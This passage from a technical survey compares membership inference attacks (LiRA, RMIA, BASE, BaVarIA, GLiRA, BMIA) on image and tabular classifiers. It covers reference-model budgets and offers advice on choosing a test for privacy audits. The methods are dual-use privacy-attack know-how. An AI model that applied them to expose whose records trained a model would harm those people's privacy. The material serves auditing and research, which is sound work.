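### Non-members from outside the population

Data extraction differs from the membership game because its non-members come from outside the population. Most of the candidates an attacker generates don't resemble the training data at all, and the test has to reject them using only OUT models.

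To imitate this, Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using 127 OUT models and replaced the non-members with CINIC-10 pictures of the same kinds of object. Offline LiRA did little better than random guessing. RMIA had an AUC at least 21% higher than an attack by Ye and colleagues, which compares the target model's loss on a record with the OUT models' losses. The single-threshold loss test also had a high AUC, because models are less confident about unfamiliar pictures, but it found almost no members at low FPRs.

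When the non-members were pure noise, RMIA's lead in AUC grew to at least 61%, and LiRA did much worse than random guessing. This result comes from a single target model, and another might give a different result. A network may respond to all noise images in much the same way, so peculiarities of one model could shift all their scores together.

The offline correction explains much of RMIA's success here. For these tests the researchers set a to 0, so Pr(x) could never be below 0.5. Suppose the OUT models give a noise picture's label a probability of about 0.02 and the target gives it 0.10. The rescaled logit rises from −3.9 to −2.2, and if the OUT models agree closely, under LiRA this is strong evidence of membership. Under RMIA, Pr(x) = 0.51 and the ratio R(x) = 0.10/0.51 = 0.20, which is very low. A hard member with the same OUT average and a target probability of 0.95 gets a ratio of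 1.86, so RMIA can reject the noise without rejecting the hard member.

The AUC again makes the result look better for an attacker than it is. As Zarifzadeh and colleagues raised the share of CINIC-10 pictures among the non-members, RMIA's AUC rose but its TPR at zero FPR fell, though it was still higher than that of the other attacks. Most unfamiliar pictures are easy to reject. At some thresholds, the FPR was over 80% for ordinary non-members and almost zero for the CINIC-10 pictures. But a few unfamiliar pictures score very high, and these determine the TPR at zero FPR.

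### Is LiRA an averaged version of RMIA?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that RMIA is more powerful than LiRA in principle and also needs less computation. LiRA's OUT models train on random data, so they represent all the possible replacements for x at once. In their view, LiRA loses power because it averages over comparisons that RMIA makes separately, and it also does not calibrate against population records. They conclude that RMIA "strictly dominates" LiRA over the whole ROC curve.

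Their description of LiRA is right, but their equations don't support the conclusion that averaging loses power. By Bayes' rule, the averaged comparison is R(x) divided by the average of R(z). That average is the same for every record tested on a given target, so dividing by it doesn't change the order of the records. The RMIA score also never ranks a record with a lower ratio above one with a higher ratio. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* proves this for γ = 1, and the argument about γ above extends it to other values.

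The four population records in the worked example have an average ratio of 1.05. The table adds two more records to compare with x:

| R of the tested record | Divided by the average | RMIA score at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 1.56 (record x) | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.0 |

Both columns rank the records in the same order, except that RMIA gives the last two the same score. If either method loses information here, it is RMIA, which counts wins. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), a later version of the test, replaces the count with a weighted average of the logarithms of the pairwise ratios.

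The Neyman–Pearson lemma leads to the same conclusion. In the membership game, a random record takes a non-member's place in the training set, so the average over replacements is the correct null hypothesis. If the tester could compute the likelihoods exactly, no test could outperform LiRA's ratio.

In practice the tester has to estimate the terms of the pairwise ratio. RMIA has an advantage here because an average probability takes fewer models to estimate than LiRA's normal curves. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested this by also computing the ratio directly, from normal distributions fitted to the models' outputs. The direct method needs some models trained on x but not z, and others trained on z but not x. If each model trains on a random half of the pool, about a quarter of the models are of each kind.

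With 64 reference models, or about 16 of each kind, the direct method was slightly better than the Bayes version in both AUC and TPR at low FPRs. With four models, or about one of each kind, the Bayes version was better on every dataset, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 6.6% higher. Both methods compare x with population records, so that comparison can't explain the difference. This experiment suggests that much of RMIA's strength with few models comes from the Bayes version's simpler estimate, although *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* attributes that strength to the population records.

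An experiment by Niu and colleagues seems to favour comparing a record with population records. They started with LiRA's likelihood ratio, then counted the record's wins against them, then replaced the count with a graded measure of how decisive each win was. The table gives the online TPR at zero FPR.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA's ratio alone | 1.96% | 7.61% | 3.01% |
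| + counting wins | 3.32% | 12.82% | 5.40% |
| + graded wins | 3.43% | 13.20% | 5.54% |

Counting wins raised the TPR by about 70 to 80%, yet the same paper contains a proof that this step leaves the power unchanged when the IN and OUT outputs have equal spread. A score that keeps the records in the same order can't have a better ROC curve, so the gain probably comes from another difference between the implementations, such as how they combine altered copies. Another objection to RMIA is that it counts a narrow win as much as an overwhelming one. Grading the wins by their margin, the last step, added so little that this hardly matters when there are plenty of population records.

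Comparing a record with population records corrects for a target that is more confident than the reference models on every record. If the target gives every record 10% more probability than the reference models do, each record's ratio rises by 10%, but the pairwise ratios don't change. A threshold chosen on one target is therefore more likely to work on another.

Because RMIA averages the OUT models' outputs, it also loses information about their spread, which LiRA uses. Two records with the same OUT average and the same target probability get the same RMIA score, even if the OUT models agree closely on one and vary widely on the other. Niu and colleagues add that RMIA does not explicitly use the smaller spread of members' outputs, which LiRA can use if there are enough models to measure it.

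The claim of strict dominance also has a direct counterexample. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), RMIA at γ = 2 had an AUC of 0.68 on 24 especially vulnerable records, while LiRA had 0.80. That is too few records to show which test is better overall, but they are the kind an auditor most wants to find.

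## Choosing between LiRA and RMIA for a given budget

The budget K, the number of reference models a tester can train, affects LiRA much more than it affects RMIA. Researchers disagree about which test finds more members at a given budget, partly because they compared different versions of both.

### Why LiRA weakens below 64 models

In the original LiRA experiments on CIFAR-10, the online test's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose little beyond 64 reference models and fell quickly with fewer. Error in estimating the distribution of each record's outputs explains both results. If a record's n outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n, and their estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)).

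| Reference models (K) | Outputs per group | Typical error of the mean | Typical error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.71σ | 141% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50σ | 82% |
| 16 | 8 | 0.35σ | 53% |
| 64 | 32 | 0.18σ | 25% |
| 256 | 128 | 0.09σ | 13% |

Quadrupling the number of models only halves the errors, so the first few dozen models help most.

LiRA is sensitive to these errors because its log-ratio divides by the variance. For record A in the LiRA example, the distance from the OUT mean contributed 2.72 to the log-ratio, which multiplies the likelihood ratio by 15. If the variance estimated from four OUT outputs were half the true value, the contribution would be 5.44 and the factor about 230. Pooling the variance over all records avoids the largest errors in the variance, but the tester still has to estimate two means per record.

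RMIA averages the probabilities from all K models and does not estimate a variance. Its offline correction also reduces the effect of errors in that average. Suppose many OUT models would give a hard record an average probability of 0.15, but the tester's only model gives it 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 would make the ratio three times too high. With the correction at a = 0.3, Pr(x) is 0.38 instead of 0.45, so the ratio is only 17% too high.

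*Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) instead credits the comparison RMIA makes with population records, but it doesn't change the order of the records within a single target model.

### The 2024 comparison

Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the tests on the same ten CIFAR-10 target models, with 18 queries per record. For the online tests, half of the reference models were trained on the record being tested (IN) and half were not (OUT).

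| Reference models | Test | AUC | TPR at zero FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 53.2% | 0.25% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 68.6% | 0.51% |
| 2 | LiRA, offline | 54.4% | 0.27% |
| 2 | LiRA, online | 64.0% | 0.43% |
| 2 | RMIA, offline | 70.1% | 0.91% |
| 4 | LiRA, offline | 54.6% | 0.57% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 67.0% | 0.51% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 71.0% | 2.13% |
| 127 | LiRA, offline | 55.2% | 0.72% |
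| 127 | RMIA, offline | 71.7% | 3.14% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 72.0% | 2.01% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 72.3% | 3.15% |

With up to four reference models, RMIA was clearly better than LiRA. Even without IN models, RMIA beat online LiRA. The same was true on CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a dataset of shopping records. RMIA also led with two reference models when the target was a set of decision trees instead of a neural network.

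Going from one reference model to 127 raises RMIA's TPR at zero FPR sixfold but its AUC by only three points. A tester who needs confident answers about individual records therefore benefits from more models even with RMIA. One model seems nearly enough if only AUC matters.

On ImageNet, whose models had much larger training sets, few reference models gave either test much power at low FPRs.

| Reference models | Test | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
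|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 58.7% | 0.01% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 72.2% | 0.06% |
| 2 | LiRA, online | 67.6% | 0.01% |
| 2 | RMIA, offline | 74.0% | 0.16% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 71.4% | 0.01% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 75.0% | 0.45% |

At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA did no better here than random guessing. RMIA with four models found 45 times as many members as guessing would, but it still missed more than 99% of them.

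With 254 models, the two attacks perform more similarly than the claim that RMIA is superior at any budget suggests. On CIFAR-100, LiRA had a higher AUC (91.5% versus 91.0%), while RMIA had a higher TPR at zero FPR (7.8% versus 7.1%). The TPR figures are averages over ten targets, with standard deviations of two to three points, so the difference could easily be chance. RMIA's lead of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it is more than three times its standard error, if the two sets of results are independent. The experiment strongly supports RMIA with one to four models, but with 254 it supports RMIA only on some datasets.

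### Later results with many models

Most later comparisons with many reference models favour LiRA. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) found that LiRA was the best of four tests, including RMIA, with 256 models on CIFAR-10. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* also found LiRA stronger than RMIA when there were enough reference models, especially at low FPRs.

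That result depended on γ and the number of population records. On a small language model with 10 million weights, RMIA's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell to zero at γ = 1.1 or more when RMIA used 10,000 population records, because of the problem with ties described earlier. With 300,000 population records, RMIA still found members at similar values of γ.

The dispute extends to transfer learning. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, adapted large pretrained image networks to smaller datasets and found LiRA strongest in most experiments. RMIA's success changed less with the number of reference models but never exceeded LiRA's, and both tests levelled off beyond 64 models. They also found RMIA sensitive to γ.

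Pradhan and colleagues write that RMIA helps when the tester can train only a few models and matches LiRA when there are many. They had many, so they used LiRA. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* describes RMIA as comparable in power to LiRA with far fewer models, but treats LiRA as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. Neither statement comes from a new direct comparison, so they add little to the evidence.

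The largest comparison is Brännvall's from 2026, which covers 12 combinations of dataset and network. It differs from the 2024 experiment in several ways:

| | Zarifzadeh and colleagues | Brännvall |
|---|---|---|
| Target models per result | 10 | 32 |
| Low-FPR measure | TPR at 0.01% and at zero FPR | TPR at 1% FPR, with some results at 0.1% |
| RMIA's γ | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities used by RMIA | A modified formula on CIFAR and CINIC-10 | Ordinary probabilities |
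| Offline RMIA | With a correction for the missing IN models | Without the correction |
| Online LiRA, AUC on CIFAR-10 | 72.0% (254 models) | 72.0% (64 models) |
| Online RMIA, AUC on CIFAR-10 | 72.3% (254 models) | 69.1% (64 models) |

LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 is the same in both experiments, so the results differ mostly in how well RMIA works. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNets, where LiRA's AUC was 91.5% in the earlier experiment and 90.8% in the later one, while RMIA's fell from 91.0% to 88.2%. A difference in the number of reference models can't explain much of RMIA's drop, since RMIA barely improves beyond 64 models.

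The modified probability formula is a possible cause, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that changing its settings had little effect on the AUC. The number of queries is another. With one query instead of 18, their RMIA also had an AUC of 69.2%, but LiRA's AUC also fell, to 68.9%. The two experiments used different target models, so neither explanation is certain. RMIA may not repeat its 2024 results in a different implementation.

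Offline LiRA's results differ even more between papers. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 55.2% with 127 models in the 2024 experiment and 67.7% with 64 models in Brännvall's. Part of RMIA's large offline lead in 2024 therefore comes from an unusually weak LiRA baseline.

### BASE, a simpler way to compute RMIA

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* introduced BASE, short for Bayes-approximate membership status estimation. It starts from the probability that a record is a member given the target model, then uses reference models to approximate the parts that no one can compute exactly. After dropping a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the score for one record is

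BASE = −loss_target − log(average of e^(−loss) over the K reference models)

Because e^(−loss) is the probability p of the correct label, the score is

BASE = log(p_target / average p) = log R(x)

where R(x) is the same ratio that RMIA computes before comparing a record with the population. Record x in the RMIA example had a ratio of 1.56, so its BASE score is log(1.56) = 0.44.

The same paper proves that BASE and RMIA at γ = 1 are equivalent. Both rank records by R(x), so they have the same ROC curve as long as there are enough population records to avoid ties. Brännvall checked this by computing both scores from the same models and found no difference in AUC at any budget.

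To score a single record, RMIA with 2,500 population records queries each model 2,501 times, while BASE queries it once. This difference disappears when an auditor tests the whole dataset, because the audit already produces outputs for the records that RMIA would use as comparisons. RMIA has two advantages that the ROC curve doesn't show. Its threshold gives the approximate FPR, and its score adjusts for an unusually confident target model.

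The equivalence holds only online. For offline use, BASE multiplies the logarithm of the average by a factor α between 0 and 1, while RMIA adjusts the average probability itself. The hard non-member in the earlier example has a loss of 1.5 on the target and an OUT average equivalent to a loss of 3.0. With α = 1, its score is −1.5 + 3.0 = 1.5, which makes it look like a member, but α = 0.5 lowers the score to −1.5 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 0. According to the BASE paper, offline BASE outperforms offline RMIA.

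### Four tests in one family

Brännvall then connected BASE to LiRA. All these tests can be derived from the same likelihood ratio between two distributions, but they differ in how much they estimate separately for each record. The family has four members, named BASE1 to BASE4:

- **BASE1** = log(p_target) − log(average p over all models)
- **BASE2** = (μ_in − μ_out) × (φ − (μ_in + μ_out)/2)
- **BASE3** = BASE2 / σ²
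- **BASE4** = (φ − μ_out)²/(2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)²/(2σ_in²) + log(σ_out/σ_in)

BASE1 estimates one number per record and ranks records as RMIA does at γ = 1. BASE2 estimates separate IN and OUT means but assumes one variance for all records, whose value doesn't affect the ranking. BASE3 also estimates a variance for each record, shared by its IN and OUT models. BASE4, the full online version of LiRA, estimates separate IN and OUT variances as well as means, so it needs four numbers per record.

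BASE3 multiplies the output's distance from the midpoint between the two means by (μ_in − μ_out)/σ². BASE1 drops this factor and keeps only the distance from a central value. Dropping the factor doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for every record, so RMIA in effect assumes that records on which membership has a larger effect also have proportionally larger variance.

The table applies the formulas to three records. Each has a target output of 5 and a midpoint of 4, and its IN and OUT models have the same standard deviation. For easier comparison, BASE1 is the distance from the midpoint on the rescaled-logit scale.

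| Record | OUT mean | IN mean | Standard deviation | BASE1 | BASE2 | BASE3 and BASE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Records C and D satisfy RMIA's assumption because D's means are four times as far apart as C's and its variance is four times as large. BASE1 correctly gives them equal scores, whereas BASE2 ranks D too high because it doesn't account for the extra variance. Record E breaks the assumption. The evidence that it is a member is much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of e^4, or about 55, compared with 2.7 for the others. BASE3 and BASE4 can detect this difference with enough models to estimate the variance, but BASE1 can't.

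The simpler tests should do better when there are few reference models, because estimation errors should outweigh what the extra parameters add, and the more complex tests should do better when there are many.

### Testing the prediction

Brännvall trained two kinds of network on each of six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10, and tables of location, shopping and hospital records. The budgets ranged from 4 to 254 reference models, with 32 repeats per budget, each using a different target model. The table averages the published online results over the 12 combinations of network and dataset, which Brännvall calls testbeds.

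| Test | TPR at 1% FPR, K = 8 | K = 64 | K = 254 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE1 (RMIA at γ = 1) | 15.7% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| BASE2 | 19.4% | 23.9% | 24.5% |
| BASE3 | 16.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| BASE4 (LiRA with separate variances) | 7.1% | 26.6% | 28.3% |

With 8 models, BASE4 was the weakest test on every testbed. With 254, it beat BASE1 on all 12. It overtook BASE1 at around 32 to 64 models, where each group has 16 to 32 outputs for estimating its variance. RMIA gained only half a point from the last 190 models, because more models could do little to make its estimates more precise.

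To measure how well the whole order matched the prediction, Brännvall looked at every pair of tests and gave it a weight equal to the difference between their results. The score is

S = (total weight of pairs in the predicted order − total weight of pairs in the wrong order) / total weight

S ranges from −1 to +1. For TPR at low FPRs, it was significantly above zero on all 12 testbeds, with both 8 and 254 models.

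A positive S does not mean that RMIA (BASE1) was the best test with 8 models. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the TPRs of BASE1 to BASE4 were 35.1%, 56.6%, 46.3% and 25.4%. RMIA came third, but S was +0.37, mostly because BASE4 was far behind BASE2 and BASE3. With 8 models, the full predicted order held on only six of the twelve testbeds. BASE2 beat BASE1 on the other six, by much larger margins than BASE1 had where it won, so BASE2 has the higher average.

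### LiRA as people actually run it

With 8 models, the released LiRA code uses pooled variances, so the very poor result for BASE4 at that budget doesn't apply to it. Brännvall also tested this version, which had an average TPR of 20.6%, compared with 15.7% for RMIA. It was ahead on eight testbeds, RMIA on three, and they tied on one. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Testbed | RMIA, K = 8 | Released LiRA, K = 8 | RMIA, K = 254 | Released LiRA, K = 254 |
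|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 9.8% | 9.2% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 35.1% | 58.7% | 43.4% | 68.2% |
| CINIC-10, Wide ResNet | 11.1% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Location records, 3 layers | 22.5% | 34.4% | 28.6% | 45.2% |
| Shopping records, 3 layers | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

On three of these testbeds, LiRA with 8 models found more members than RMIA with 254, so switching from RMIA to LiRA helped more than training over 30 times as many models.

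These results weaken the paper's advice to prefer RMIA at small budgets. They support that advice when the alternative is LiRA with separate variances, but hardly anyone would run that version with 8 models. With the released code, LiRA caught up with RMIA at 8 models or fewer on most testbeds. It may need more on CIFAR-10, where RMIA still led with 8 models, and much of the evidence for RMIA comes from that dataset.

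LiRA's TPR also rises unusually sharply between 32 and 64 models, because the released code switches from pooled to separate variances in that range. A tester with 40 or 50 models should therefore try both. BaVarIA, Brännvall's variant of LiRA, makes this switch gradual.

### Exceptions

The budget alone doesn't always predict which test will perform better. With 64 models, RMIA still had a higher TPR than LiRA at an FPR of 1% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (4.7% vs. 3.9%) and on the shopping records with a three-layer network (3.7% vs. 3.1%). Both target models leaked relatively little, so the records may have differed too little for LiRA's extra estimates to help.

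The AUC followed the predicted order less closely than the TPR did. With 8 models, the prediction failed on four testbeds, including both networks trained on location records. With 254 models, it failed for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.1%, BASE2 did better than BASE1 on about half of the testbeds shown at K = 8, but Brännvall warns that 32 repeats are too few for precise results at such a low FPR. The repeats also share a pool of models, so they are not fully independent.

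Private training reverses the order. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits each record's effect on a weight update and adds random noise. With the strongest noise tested (ε of about 6 to 9), RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA on all four testbeds, even with 64 models. This advantage was of little practical use, since RMIA's TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 1.2 to 1.5%.

The noise added by DP-SGD explains only part of RMIA's lead in that experiment. DP-SGD also required changes to the image networks and the training settings. When Brännvall trained these altered models without privacy protection, RMIA already had a higher TPR than LiRA on CIFAR-100 (9.3% to 8.2%) and on location records (15.3% to 13.9%). Changing the training setup can therefore affect which test is stronger at the same budget.

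A second collection of models, trained without image augmentation or other protections against overfitting, leaked much more membership information than the first. With 64 reference models, LiRA still did better than BASE3, and RMIA did worst.

It is less clear which datasets benefit most from LiRA. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* tested it on models that classify linked records. With many reference models, LiRA improved greatly on two small citation networks but only modestly on other datasets. The paper attributes the difference to how closely the outputs follow a normal distribution.

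Brännvall's results don't fit that explanation well. A statistical test rejected normality for the IN outputs of 85% of location records with the three-layer network and 74% of CIFAR-100 images with the ResNet-18. If the outputs had been normal, it would have done so for about 5%. Yet LiRA's lead over RMIA on these two testbeds was among its largest. Evidently, a rough estimate of each record's spread can be useful even when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Checking for normality is still worthwhile, but a failed check is not a reason to reject LiRA.

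### Offline tests

The choice is harder without IN models. Brännvall's average results over the 12 testbeds were close in AUC but favoured LiRA at low FPRs:

| Reference models | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | TPR at 1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 1% FPR, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.5% | 76.3% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| 64 | 77.2% | 76.9% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| 254 | 77.5% | 77.0% | 23.3% | 18.5% |

RMIA ran without its offline correction here, which probably weakened its results. The 2024 experiment used the correction but compared RMIA with a much weaker version of LiRA. Neither experiment compared the best offline versions of both tests.

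### A test for each budget

An auditor who trains both IN and OUT models can choose a test afterwards. LiRA, RMIA and BASE2 can all use the same models, and computing another score takes very little compute compared with training. The auditor can treat each reference model in turn as the target, use the others to attack it, and see which test has the highest TPR at the chosen FPR. This requires no information about the real target's members, because the auditor knows the training data of every reference model.

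The auditor should choose a test this way before scoring the real target. Running several tests on the real target and reporting whichever flags the most members would overstate the result.

| Reference models | Test to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Offline RMIA, with its correction | It clearly led at these budgets in 2024, even against online LiRA. Expect few confident answers about individual records. |
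| 8 to 32, with IN models | LiRA with pooled variances, checked against RMIA | With 8 models, LiRA led on 8 of 12 testbeds, but RMIA led on CIFAR-10. |
| 8 or more, OUT models only | Both, compared on reference models | Published offline results conflict, and the implementations differ. |
| 64 to 128, with IN models | LiRA with separate variances | It led on 10 of 12 testbeds with 64 models. |
| More than 128, with IN models | LiRA with separate variances | On average, going from 64 to 254 models added only 1.7 points to its TPR. The extra computation may be better spent on more target models. |
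| Any number, target trained with DP-SGD | RMIA, checked against LiRA | RMIA led under strong noise, though both were close to guessing. |

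## Cheaper variants and substitutes

A tester without enough computing power to train the usual number of reference models can extract more information from each one, replace most of them with variants of a single model, or use a method that doesn't need them. A developer who only needs to know how much a model leaks overall can skip the attack. The methods that require the least computation usually need access that only the developer has, and some provide no information about a particular record.

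### BaVarIA: a gradual switch between variances

Brännvall's BaVarIA (Bayesian variance inference attack) moves gradually from LiRA's pooled variance to a separate variance for each record, instead of switching at a fixed number of models. It starts with a prior, an initial guess about the variance, and updates it as more model outputs become available.

Two numbers describe the prior for each group (IN or OUT), a shape and a scale. The guessed variance is scale/(shape − 1). Suppose a record has n outputs in the group, with mean m and squared deviations from that mean adding up to S. The update is

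new shape = shape + n/2

new scale = scale + S/2 + κn(m − μ)²/(2(κ + n))

estimated variance = new scale / (new shape − 1)

Here μ is the group's average output over all records, and κ sets how strongly the prior ties the record's own mean to that average.

A prior with shape 3 and scale 4 gives a guessed variance of 4/2 = 2. If a record has four outputs whose mean equals μ and whose squared deviations add up to 1, the new shape is 5, the new scale is 4.5, and the estimated variance is 4.5/4, or about 1.13. This prior has the same weight as four outputs, so the estimate lies halfway between the guessed variance of 2 and the outputs' raw variance of 0.25. With 128 outputs of the same spread, the estimate is 20/66, or about 0.30, and the prior has little effect.

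The difference in variance greatly changes the likelihood ratio. If the target's output is 2 above the OUT mean, that distance multiplies the ratio by almost 3,000 when the variance is 0.25 and by about 6 when it is 1.13.

Brännvall's default prior is weaker than the one in this example. It has a shape of 2 and a scale equal to the pooled variance, so it has only as much weight as two outputs. The last term of the new scale also makes the test more conservative for unusual records by raising their estimated variance. If the mean of the four outputs were 3 away from μ, with κ at its default of 1, the estimated variance would be 2.0 instead of 1.13, even though the outputs would be just as close together.

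The table gives average TPRs at an FPR of 1% over Brännvall's 12 testbeds.

| Setting | Released LiRA | BaVarIA |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 8 models | 20.6% | 21.4% |
| Online, 64 models | 26.6% | 27.2% |
| Offline, 64 models | 21.6% | 24.6% |

With 64 models, BaVarIA was better than online LiRA on all 12 testbeds, but never by more than one percentage point. The average gain is about a third of what LiRA gains from another 190 models. The average gain is largest with 32 models, at 1.8 points, because LiRA still uses the pooled variance with that many models. With 8 models, the average is misleading because LiRA tied or led by small margins on seven testbeds, while BaVarIA won by up to 2.7 points on the location and hospital records.

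The offline gain is larger because BaVarIA supplies an IN curve, which offline LiRA lacks. When a record has no IN outputs, n is 0 and the update returns the prior unchanged, so every such record gets the same general IN curve. An offline tester can estimate this curve from the reference models' outputs on their own training records. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the TPR rose from 57.9% to 66.3%, but it fell on both CIFAR-10 testbeds, in one case from 8.7% to 7.4%. RMIA's offline correction compensates for the missing IN outputs in a different way, but Brännvall ran RMIA without it, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

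A second version of BaVarIA replaces the normal curves with Student's t-distributions, whose heavier tails allow for errors in the estimates. With four models it raised the AUC by 0.009 but lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 1.6 points, so the normal version suits an auditor who cares about low FPRs. Both versions take about as long to compute as LiRA and need no extra models.

### Distilling reference models from the target

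Ordinary reference models resemble the target only because the tester trains them in a similar way. In *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024), the tester instead queries the target on the reference data and trains each reference model to reproduce the target's outputs, a technique known as knowledge distillation. The tester then computes the offline LiRA score as usual. The attack worked best when training used only the target's outputs and ignored the correct labels.

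One version of GLiRA compares the two models' probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other compares their raw scores, using the squared difference. A service that returns only probabilities hides the raw scores, but the tester can recover them approximately:

raw score for a label = log(its probability) − average of log(probability) over all labels

For probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, this gives 1.94, −0.77 and −1.17. The formula assumes that the raw scores add up to zero, which was nearly true of the networks tested. Using the recovered scores instead of the raw ones made no noticeable difference to the attack.

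The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% against a ResNet-34, with 128 OUT models for every test.

| Reference models | Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | LiRA, offline | 2.3% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-34 | GLiRA, probabilities | 5.3% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | GLiRA, raw scores | 6.1% | 17.6% | 5.0% |
| VGG16 | LiRA, offline | 3.2% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| VGG16 | GLiRA, probabilities | 4.0% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
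| VGG16 | GLiRA, raw scores | 4.7% | 14.7% | 4.9% |

On CIFAR-100, GLiRA with the wrong architecture found more members than LiRA with the right one, so distillation can make up for some of what an outsider doesn't know about the target. Giving the reference models more training data than the target had weakened LiRA but not GLiRA. GLiRA still needs similar data, since it weakened when the reference models trained on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 and the target on the CIFAR-10 part. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 allows only ten false positives. On that dataset, LiRA even did better with the wrong architecture than with the right one.

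GLiRA makes each reference model more useful, but the models don't take less compute to train. Galichin and colleagues still trained 128 models per target and left reducing that number to future work. Distilled models also work only for the target they copy, so a company that retrains its model each month would have to distil a new set each time. Ordinary OUT models can be reused for every target trained in the same way.

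### Many samples from one reference model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?*, reduce the number of models to one. Their Bayesian Membership Inference Attack (BMIA) treats the trained weights as the centre of a cloud of plausible weights and draws variants from it:

1. Train one OUT model on data from the population.
2. Measure how sharply its training loss rises when the weights of its last layer change. Fit a normal distribution to those weights, wide in the directions where the loss barely changes and narrow where it rises steeply. This step is called a Laplace approximation.
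3. Draw M sets of weights from that distribution and compute the record's output under each. The output is the correct label's raw score minus the highest other score, which is close to the rescaled logit.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation s of the M outputs, and compare them with the target's output φ:

t = (φ − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/M))

A high t means the target's output is unusually high for a non-member. Drawing the samples takes far less time than training. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. All the tests are offline, and the reference models shared no training records with the target.

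| Reference models | Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMIA | 2.8% | 13.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | RMIA | 0.7% | 2.5% | not reported |
| 8 | LiRA | 1.7% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 8 | RMIA | 1.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 64 | LiRA | 4.1% | 13.2% | not reported |
| 64 | RMIA | 3.0% | 14.5% | not reported |

On ImageNet, training the single model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 78 hours for eight models. If these results hold up elsewhere, BMIA would be a better choice than RMIA for a tester who can train only one model.

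Some of LiRA's published results in the main comparison look like copying errors, because they are identical on unrelated datasets, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. With four models, LiRA's TPRs at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% are 0.83% and 5.42% on both CIFAR-10 and the hospital records. With two models, they are 0.30% and 2.96% on both the hospital records and ImageNet. These matches don't affect the rows shown above.

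The theory also doesn't fully explain the results. Liu and colleagues derive the variance of the gap between a non-member's output on the target and the average over K reference models with M samples each:

variance = (1 + 1/K) × V_data + (1 + 1/(KM)) × V_weights

V_data is the variance from the choice of training data, and V_weights is the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Extra samples reduce only the contribution of V_weights. With one model and unlimited samples, the variance is 2V_data + V_weights. With eight ordinary models, it is 1.125 × (V_data + V_weights), which is lower unless V_weights is more than seven times V_data. BMIA's lead over LiRA with eight models may instead come from its estimate of each record's spread, which uses many samples rather than eight outputs.

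BMIA's standard deviation is probably too small, because a single model can't show how the outputs would change with different training data. A tester can use t to rank records but shouldn't read the resulting p-value as an FPR. A version of BMIA for several models estimates both variances. With 64 models, its TPR was 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on CIFAR-100, so BMIA's advantage over LiRA and RMIA nearly disappears when the tester can train a full set of models.

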